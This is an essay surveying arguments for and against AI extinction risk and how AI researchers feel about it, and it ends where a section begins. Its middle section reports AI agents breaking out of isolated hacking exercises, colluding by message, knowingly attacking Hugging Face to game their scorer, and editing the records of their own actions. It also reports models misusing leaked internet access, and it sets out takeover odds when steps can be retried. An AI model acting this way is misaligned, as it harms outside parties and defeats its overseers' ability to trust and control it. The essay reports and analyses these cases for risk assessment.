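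Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption is persuasive and fits the way most companies buy software. It is less persuasive about an AI that behaves well in small jobs because it has little to gain there from behaving badly, which is also the problem with testing Bob as mock dictator of a town. They treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release, which assumes that developers will notice it. Their argument also depends on people being careful about what they connect AI to, and on the danger coming only with adoption, but an AI company can give a new model thousands of computers on the day it finishes training.

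### Marcus on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers they need not worry about the extinction Coxon had described on CNN. Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry. He defended Coxon against personal attacks, accepted that many people at the leading companies really fear extinction, and found it terrifying that they had talked themselves into building AI anyway. In another post, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he wrote that Coxon exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon but gave a plausible picture of dangerous thinking at two leading labs.

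Marcus objects to the last step of the argument. Even if machines wanted to take over, were superintelligent and could not simply be unplugged, he argues, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence would lead to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen anyone do this "with nuance and sophistication". He thinks people who predict extinction know a lot about AI but very little about war.

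He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far, and he reviewed it for the Times Literary Supplement in 2025. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the review at length. Marcus agreed with much of the book. He accepted that AI might go rogue, that nobody has solved alignment and that solving it will be very hard. He also thought superintelligence might come relatively soon, and that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. He then reduced the book's argument to three premises:

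1. Superintelligence will inevitably come, and it will be smarter than us.
2. Any AI smarter than every human will inevitably seek to eliminate all humans.
3. People can do nothing to stop this except not build superintelligence.

Marcus mostly accepts the first premise. He wrote in 2026 that superintelligence does not exist yet but presumably will. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need it to be inevitable, since they argue about what would happen if it were built, as the "If" in their book's title indicates.

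#### Would a superintelligence want people dead?

Marcus doubts the second premise because existing AI systems have shown no malice towards people. Mowshowitz replies that the book predicts indifference, not malice. He would restate the premise to say that a superintelligence built with current techniques would pursue some goal so effectively that humans would be unlikely to survive. Bensinger and colleagues also think the danger comes from wrong goals.

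The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate because evolution gave humans both, and that a designed intelligence need not have that desire. In November 2026, after exchanging open letters with Scott Alexander, he published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that separates AI safety from AI doom. Alexander disagreed with Pinker, and in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) he called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

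Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't bring ambition, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't assume a drive to dominate. An AI might seek power only as a means to a dull goal. It is less clear that a real AI would pursue a goal to such lengths. Mowshowitz's restatement assumes a system that keeps optimising long after most people would be satisfied, but training could instead produce systems with many moderate and competing goals, as evolution did in humans. So Marcus is right to reject "inevitably", but an AI's lack of malice is weak evidence that it is safe.

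#### Could people fight back?

Against the third premise, Marcus quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's remark that no plan survives contact with the enemy. He argues that an AI's first attack might fail, and that people would then unite and fight. He also accuses the book of a statistical error. In its scenario, an AI builds biological weapons and blackmails the people in its way, who all give in, and the authorities notice none of it. Marcus considers each step unlikely and the whole sequence therefore very unlikely.

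Mowshowitz answers that the AI in the story tries many things, expects some to fail and keeps alternatives ready. Alternatives can greatly raise the chance of success. Suppose a takeover needs five steps, each with an even chance of working. If a single failure ends the attempt, the chance of success is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the AI can try each step three times, each has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of working, and the chance of success is 0.875⁵, or about 51%. That advantage depends on whether people notice a failed attempt and can prevent the next one. Marcus expects that they would. Mowshowitz thinks it naive to expect anyone to turn off all the server farms at the first sign of trouble, even if no AI was working to prevent it.

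Mowshowitz also points out that the book's advice holds even if Marcus is right on this point, because a good chance that a superintelligence would win a war against humanity is enough reason not to build one. This seems right. Marcus's objection counts much more against the certainty in the book's title than against its recommendation, and his own doubt that the benefits are worth the risks supports that recommendation.

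His demand for an explanation is still reasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with Stockfish doesn't answer it, because people know that chess can be won but not whether intelligence alone can kill 8 billion people spread over every continent. Some people would probably survive even a terrible pandemic or a nuclear war. But an existential catastrophe doesn't require killing everyone. If a superintelligence permanently took control and left a few million people alive, the book's title would be wrong, but the takeover would still be one of the worst events in history.

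### The attack on Hugging Face

The most useful test of these views so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which LeCun and his opponents both cite. The fullest public account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written.

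OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, each supposedly isolated from the others. The people who wrote the exercises estimate that 30–40% of them are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other. Within days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the exercises were scored so that they could trick the scoring system into giving them a pass.

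The attack was unnecessary because the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the exercises. They held back from using this method because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist.

#### Did the agents do what OpenAI asked?

LeCun says that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that OpenAI had put them in leaky, badly designed containers. His first claim is wrong if he means that the agents followed their instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly told each agent to use one particular weakness in its target and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it. They also realised that attacking Hugging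 Face was out of bounds and unethical, but over 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined in.

A more defensible version of his point is that the behaviour could be a side effect of ordinary training, which is roughly what people who worry about alignment have predicted. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had trained them to try hard. They also received requests from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

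LeCun has better evidence for the second half of his reading, from the days before the attack. On 4 July heavy activity by agents caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the weakness the agents had found and moved to a fresh system, which erased the agents' earlier messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again by other means. More careful engineers might well have prevented this, but OpenAI had just had a warning and had fixed the fault it knew about.

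Some security experts share LeCun's view of the incidents but not his confidence. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". He thinks better security is a much more attainable place to start than alignment, and he declines to predict the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, warns that a large group of motivated, cooperating agents will eventually find a way in. Existing defences are also designed for human attackers, who have to sleep. Both companies and more than a hundred other organisations signed an open letter calling for collective work on cyberdefence. People who put the risk of extinction at zero and people who put it at 50% can both support that work.

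Bad security and bad alignment are hard to separate in practice. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. According to Hall, the company first described these mainly as operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, which had led them to misuse the access that the faulty tests gave them. Isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the break-ins, and so would better-behaved models.

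#### What the attack implies about superintelligence

The attack weakens the argument from malice. The agents had nothing against the company they harmed. They attacked it because its computers might hold useful information, even though they knew they weren't supposed to. The attack also undermines the hope that separate AI systems would keep each other in check, because some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the rest.

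Slow adoption offered no protection either, because roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. No customer had adopted it, and no regulator had approved it. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that ordinary controls would have worked if OpenAI had used them properly. But their argument is strongest for hospitals and banks, and this danger arose inside the laboratory.

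Other findings favour the sceptics. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators did not report that they sought power for its own sake. Many agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, but they did so to fool the automated scorer. Summarising the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents were also far from able to defeat humanity, since people could apparently stop most of them by accident. Most stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down, and the attack largely collapsed. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, about two days after the serious break-in began. Some of those agents noted that they had lost access and decided to wait.

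The investigation left open the most important questions about the future. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced their behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also had so much text to read that they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it. People who hope to control AI by monitoring it will often face the same difficulty, because AI writes more than humans can read.

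The attack is therefore good evidence that present training can produce agents that knowingly break rules together, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone. It is consistent with both sides' views, since LeCun can regard it as a design failure that killed no one, and Yudkowsky and Soares can regard it as one of the failures that people survive.

### Which arguments depend on what AI cannot do

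Some sceptical arguments assume that AI's abilities are limited in some way, so new results can overturn them. Others concern what an AI would want, whether people could control it, or how hard it would be to kill everyone, and benchmarks will not settle those questions.

| Reason for calm | Who gives it | What 2026 adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI only reproduces what people already know | LeCun, except for mathematics and software | False in mathematics |
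| AI doesn't understand the physical world | LeCun | Still partly true |
| AI can't suddenly become superhuman | LeCun | In doubt if AI can automate AI research |
| AI has no wish to harm people | Marcus, Pinker | Agents did harm without any such wish |
| People adopt AI slowly and can control it | Narayanan and Kapoor | Agents escaped control before anyone adopted them |
| Killing everyone is extremely hard | Marcus | No direct evidence |

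On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the problems for whose answers Aaronson thought he might accept a 2% risk of catastrophe. The proof shows that AI can do more than repeat what people have already written, at least in mathematics.

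The proof doesn't contradict LeCun, who had already made an exception for mathematics in October. Some evidence also supports him on the physical world. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best got 96–98% right on a single try but averaged only 86% when they had to answer reliably across repeated tries and small variations. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A system that misreads simple pictures would struggle to run the factories and power stations it would need if it eliminated people.

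Anyone who is calm because AI cannot yet do something may lose that reason for calm, and should be ready to say what they would think if AI could do it. Many people who doubted in 2023 that AGI was possible have not been surveyed since. Marcus is in a stronger position on this point because he already expects superintelligence eventually and still doubts that it would kill everyone.

The proof has little to do with his doubts. A system can prove a theorem that people had failed to prove for 167 years without wanting anything from them, and we learn nothing from the proof about whether the system could survive losing its electricity. Studying what capable agents do when they have a real chance to gain power would give better evidence on those questions. Researchers can run such tests on present models, but a more capable system might behave differently.

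### What the sceptics fear instead

Most of these sceptics are still concerned about AI's dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI, partly because such restrictions could leave a few companies or governments in control of it. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan discusses where he sees the real risks.

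Marcus is the most alarmed of them. In October 2026 he warned that AI would cost lives and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks would be enough to prevent it (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). In 2023 he sat beside Sam Altman at a Senate hearing and argued for a national or international agency to govern AI. Soon afterwards he warned that the big companies "are not necessarily interested in the rest of us" (quoted in TerraDaily).

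Marcus now blames the people who warn of extinction for making AI companies stronger. In his reply to Cooper, he writes that every time they say AI will kill us all, investors put in billions more. He adds that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic may prove to be "one of the worst things humanity ...". He offers no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and investors had other reasons to put money in, since the products were improving quickly and selling well. LeCun, by contrast, told Forlini that talk of extinction is bad for the industry and "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

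They also disagree about what to do. LeCun opposes a slowdown, while Marcus signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Two months later, Marcus declined to sign the statement on extinction. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he challenged the AI developers who did sign it to explain why anyone who truly believed AI could end humanity would build it.

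## What people in the field say they feel

People who build AI feel more than fear. Some feel guilty, angry or resigned, and many also enjoy the work and hope it will do a lot of good. An emotion usually involves a judgement about something. If you fear AI, you think something bad may happen. If you feel guilty, you think you have done something wrong, and if you grieve, you think a loss is likely or has already happened. Two researchers can therefore be equally upset about AI but believe quite different things.

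### Fear of what AI may do

In September 2026, days after he resigned from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon told the BBC that unless AI development slows soon, there is "a strong chance" that it will end humanity in the near term. He said people still working there were frightened too. According to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), some were quietly making backup plans, such as buying rural property, because they expected instability soon.

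The colleagues who Coxon said were considering rural land apparently feared a disaster that some people would survive, since land might help during a period of unrest but would be useless against a superintelligence that kills everyone. Coxon was describing other people's feelings, but Hubinger had already confirmed that some of the staff were worried, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The same month, OpenAI vice president Aidan Clark asked whether things were moving too fast, expressing unease without making a prediction.

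Researchers can believe that AI is dangerous long before they feel afraid of it. In February 2026, Hieu Pham of OpenAI posted, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing" (quoted in Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). The word "finally" suggests that he already knew the arguments but had not been frightened by them before.

Some people in AI are also afraid for their careers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count. The 82%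 figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people are hiding a fear of catastrophe.

### Guilt and regret

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work on neural networks. He consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

After winning the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, Geoffrey Hinton distinguished two kinds of regret: guilt over doing something you knew was wrong, and regret over a reasonable choice that may turn out badly. He said he felt only the second kind about his work. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he added.

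People who work on reducing the danger often feel guilty about not doing enough. Luisa Rodriguez hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers tackling large global problems. She said on the show that every moment she spends on board games or holidays is time not spent reducing the risk. She also admitted that she wants to work hard partly because other people will admire her. Resigning might relieve an engineer who feels guilty about building AI, but it would probably make a safety researcher with Rodriguez's kind of guilt feel worse.

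### Anger at recklessness

People who are angry also judge that somebody is to blame. In his resignation post, Coxon accused both of his former employers of irresponsibility, but for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The charge against Anthropic is in one way more serious, because people who understand a danger have less excuse for adding to it. But if they really are locked in, some of the blame belongs to whoever keeps the race going.

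People who think the danger is imaginary can be just as angry, but at different people. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and writes that Coxon has been "huffing the fumes" of the factory in the title. Marcus is angry at both the companies and the people who predict extinction.

### Grief and "death with dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing his institute's new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should aim to help humanity die with a little more dignity. He made it fairly clear that he meant it, though readers who wanted to could treat the post as an April Fools' joke.

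Yudkowsky was not telling anyone to give up. He was worried that people would lose the will to work if doubling the chance of survival only took it from roughly 0% to roughly 0%. So he proposed measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival instead. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the score is

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds about one point to this score, and so does raising it from 0.01% to 0.02%. Going from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.06 points, although it saves as many expected lives as going from 1% to 2%. Someone choosing between two projects with known effects would pick the same one whether they used the probability or the score, because a higher probability always means a higher score. Using the score mostly changes how the work feels, by letting people who expect to lose still count what they achieved that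 day.

This grief in advance is reasonable only if the loss is close to certain. Rodriguez describes a milder sadness about the possible futures in which nothing she did could have helped, but she does not assume that she lives in one of them.

### The attraction of the work

In 1954 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, told a government hearing that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He said people argue about what to do with it only after it works. Hinton used to paraphrase this remark when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but by 2023 he had stopped, according to The New York Times.

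The remark is not a judgement about whether the result will be good. A researcher can find a problem beautiful and fear the solution, so enjoying the work is not evidence that someone secretly thinks it is safe. The enjoyment does help explain how people can spend their days working on something that frightens them.

The danger can also be attractive. Rodriguez said she felt a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real. She found the ideas as interesting as good science fiction, and she had a chance to work on something important that few people took seriously. Her guest Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org, thought this was common, because people like to feel they have special knowledge that matters to the fate of the world. Critics of AI safety have long suspected this, though people can also enjoy believing things that are true.

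AI researchers can feel a sense of loss when their work succeeds. Dario Amodei said in an interview quoted by Fortune that being good at writing code was "like a part of my identity", and that he was shaken to realise AI would do it better. He may also fear a catastrophe, but this sense of loss would make sense even if AI were perfectly safe.

### Calm and hope

Some people in the field, such as LeCun, are calm because they think the danger is negligible. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has called claims that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Delangue is harder to classify as calm, because OpenAI's agents had attacked his company two months earlier and he later offered to help with the measures Amodei proposed.

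Coxon says most researchers still believe that AI could do enormous good, for example by helping to cure diseases, but worry that something terrible might happen first. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who reports on the people building frontier AI, told Qureshi that their motives include genuine optimism about humanity and a belief that the technology is coming whatever anyone does. Someone who holds both views could feel hopeful and helpless at the same time.

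### Distress from overwork and distress from fear

On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times published *AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society*. According to a summary in the Korean newspaper ETNews, several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute had taken leave because of mental health difficulties or received counselling, and developers were going on sick leave and resigning. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at its offices tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax.

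Four people told the Financial Times that the strain at the institute came from the intense testing before each new model's release and the speed at which AI was improving and spreading. Testing to a deadline would be exhausting even if the models were harmless, but the speed of progress is upsetting mainly because of where it may lead. Both kinds of strain get worse when companies release models faster.

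Other cases are mostly about the workload, and the complaints don't depend on a belief that AI is dangerous. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines who previously worked at OpenAI, said in July 2026 that she was stepping down because of long-term stress and poor health. She said she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life and could no longer keep up the pace a start-up requires, according to remarks that the Chinese site ifeng relayed from Business Insider. All Global News' *AI Industry Pace Stresses Researchers* reports that more than six researchers told TechCrunch that the speed of the industry was harming their mental health and that rivalry between labs had left them isolated. *200Bn Weights of Responsibility*, a first-person essay about industry research, describes the "immense stress" of not knowing what will become of one's ideas,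 now that companies often keep results secret.

#### Greenberg's survey

The closest thing to a study is a survey that Greenberg's team ran in 2026. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. They worked on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, so the results do not describe AI researchers in general. Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of how people inside the frontier labs feel.

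| Difficulty connected with the work | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent reported six difficulties, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Greenberg found that very few had a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 80 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. People who were struggling may have been more willing to answer, while those who had already burned out and left were probably harder to reach.

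The most common problems are familiar from other ambitious professions. In a 2020 survey by the journal Nature, 51% of postdoctoral researchers across all fields had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. This is a reason to doubt that the high figures in Greenberg's survey must come from thinking about extinction. Fear of death, which is probably the problem most closely connected with extinction, came last in his survey. The two surveys asked different questions, so they do not show that AI safety is easier on people than a postdoc.

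Fear and overwork are also hard to separate because fear can cause overwork. Someone who thinks humanity has three years left may work every weekend and then suffer from the long hours. It would help to compare people who work the same hours but disagree about the danger, but Greenberg's published results do not include this comparison.

Distress about AI can also mix with older problems. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, makataomu (2026) describes trying to enter AI safety from a region with few contacts in the field, after many years of depressive feelings and low self-esteem. He put off writing the post for about six months, partly because he thought there was little time left before very powerful AI. Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, likewise warns in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* that their problems go well beyond a belief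 in doom.

### How frightened people keep working

Therapists often ask anxious patients to consider the evidence for what they fear. For example, if a friend has not replied to a message, there is probably an innocent explanation. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for someone who has studied existential risk at length and concluded that the danger is real, because reviewing the evidence again will leave them just as afraid.

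Greenberg asks people to imagine a dial that controls how much fear they feel. Rodriguez had been drawn to the idea that constant fear is the right response to such a large danger, but she decided she would turn the dial down a long way, though not to zero. Greenberg argues that fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, but that over months or years it ruins their rest and judgement, so they do less about the danger that frightened them. On this view, a calm person may be just as convinced of the danger as a terrified one.

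Rodriguez also divides the possible futures into three groups. In some, AI was never a serious threat, in others humanity was doomed from the start, and in the rest people's efforts make the difference. She acts as if she is in the last group, because her work cannot change the outcome in the other two. This reasoning about where effort can help is sound even if the last group is unlikely, but it leaves out what she gives up to do the work, whichever group she is in. She acknowledges this when she mentions the worry that people like her may be wrong about AI and wasting their careers.

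Some of Greenberg's respondents said they felt less anxious once they started concrete work, which was easier to bear than waiting. That is good news for safety researchers, but work could also calm an engineer who trains more capable models, whether or not it made anyone safer.

People inside the labs tend to give plainer explanations, such as Hinton's excuse or the fatalism that Coxon described among his colleagues.

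### What people who left say changed

Several researchers resigned within a few days in February 2026 for quite different reasons, though news reports tended to treat them as one wave of alarm. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with "deep reservations" about its advertising plans, CNN (2026) reported, because she worried that a chatbot could manipulate people who had told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic partly to write poetry, did think the world was in peril, but he wrote in his letter, quoted by The Independent, that the peril came from "a whole series of interconnected crises" and not just AI or bioweapons.

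David Robinson lost confidence in OpenAI's culture. Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. He left Google so that he could talk about the danger of AI without considering how doing so affected the company.

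## Whether alarm or calm is a guide to the danger

Hinton became afraid of AI after he changed his forecast, but feelings often don't follow beliefs. People can accept every step of an argument that AI may kill them and feel nothing, while passengers who know that flying is safe can still be afraid. Experiments on how people react to danger give reasons to distrust both the calm and the fear of AI researchers.

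### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a wall vent to see whether anyone would report it.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |
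| Three students, none of them actors | 38% (3 of 8 groups) |

If each student in a group of three had kept a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). In five of the eight groups, nobody reported it, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides their concern, sees others looking calm, and mistakenly concludes that nothing is wrong. The students who stayed put said afterwards that they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly.

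An AI researcher may be in a similar position. Work continues on schedule and colleagues seem calm, though some of them may be as worried as the researcher is. The Movchan Agency survey of AI workers suggests that people do hide worries at work, though not necessarily about catastrophe. A survey could test for pluralistic ignorance by comparing how worried researchers are with how worried they think their colleagues are. It might also find the reverse in safety organisations, with people keeping quiet about their doubts about the danger because everyone around them seems worried.

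### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky (2017) writes in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that he cannot remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. People leave anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

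Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI, because people could always dispute what a new advance meant. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one.

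Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future had not come from a model of progress, since such a model should have made the two-year question easy.

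His account of the experiment is less convincing. He thinks people hesitate because they fear looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. But the students said they did doubt it, and some had invented elaborate reasons for their doubt. This matters for AI because permission to speak would help researchers who are only embarrassed, but those whose colleagues have reassured them need evidence or arguments.

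In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), a long reply to Yudkowsky, Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepts that the experiment is a good one but doubts that people need an alarm before they act. According to a summary of the reply, people became cautious about climate change, the ozone hole, genetic engineering and nuclear weapons without any single moment at which worrying became acceptable. Concern can build up gradually, and surveys of researchers can help by showing worried people that others are worried too.

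#### Was September 2026 a fire alarm?

The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation had some of the features Yudkowsky described. Researchers had left with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Within days the heads of the leading companies were supporting a slowdown, so anyone who had been afraid of sounding foolish could now quote them.

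The resignation was also weak evidence of danger, as a fire alarm is, because Coxon mostly reported what he and his colleagues believed. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier had revealed more about the danger. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks news of this resignation spread further than news of earlier ones partly because the attack and AI's recent mathematical breakthroughs had made people more receptive to warnings (*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, 2026). OpenAI provided more evidence during the uproar when it disclosed six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

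But much of the public was already worried. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. After the resignation, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a higher figure, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a possible threat to human survival. These polls asked different questions, so they do not show that fear rose by 20 points.

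YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This rise is unlike a fire alarm, which everyone in a building hears, because it happened on only one side of American politics.

People also know what to do when a fire alarm rings because, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, schools drill children to respond to it. Nobody has practised for AGI, and there is no agreed response. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, while LeCun and Huang continued to deny that there was any danger to escape. The events of September made it easier for people to say they were frightened, but did not settle whether they should be or what they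 should do.

### Why fear follows vividness

Psychologists have a second explanation for misplaced calm, which applies even when a person is alone. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviewed evidence that what people think about a danger often differs from what they feel about it. Their thinking takes account of how likely and how bad an outcome is, while their feelings depend more on how easily they can picture it and how soon it may come. When the two conflict, feelings often determine what people do.

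In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a brief, painful electric shock.

| Outcome | Price to avoid a 1% chance | Price to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid a near-certain shock as to avoid an unlikely one. In other studies, people waiting for a possible shock had faster heart rates when they expected a stronger one, but the probability of the shock made no difference unless it was zero.

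If fear of AI works the same way, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be about as afraid as one who puts it at 50%. The strength of a researcher's fear would then be a poor guide even to that researcher's own estimate.

Vivid details can also distort the estimate. People offered to pay more for flight insurance that covered death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance that covered death from all causes, which include terrorism. AI Impacts' question about losing control of AI may have raised estimates in the same way.

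An AI takeover is hard to picture. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith already took the arguments for AI risk seriously when he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 and 2018. He could imagine nuclear war as charred cities and a pandemic as hazmat suits, but no image came to mind for AI risk. Someone in the institute's kitchen suggested "whirling knives" when he asked late one night how to imagine AI killing everyone.

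Weber (2006) explains that feelings of risk depend on experience of the world. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people are likely to feel fairly calm about AGI whether or not it is dangerous, which makes their calm weak evidence of safety.

#### Anders on what people cannot imagine

The German philosopher Günther Anders thought modern technology made this problem permanent. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), written with the atomic bomb in mind, he argued that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine or feel. He called this the "Promethean gap", after Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods in Greek myth. A person can mourn one death and perhaps picture ten, but 100,000 deaths produce no more grief than 10,000. Anders concluded that people who live calmly beside the bomb are failing to imagine it, and he urged them to stretch their imaginations and find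 the courage to be afraid.

An engineer who works on one small part of training a model can see the code and the test results, but not what a superintelligence would do with the world.

But Anders was writing after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, so he already knew what the bomb could do. We don't know whether AGI would cause a catastrophe, and failing to imagine one is not evidence that it would. People in 1900 could not have imagined most of the effects of antibiotics either. Anders gives calm researchers a reason to look harder at the danger, but the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine is not evidence of what those researchers would find.

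### The case for trusting fear

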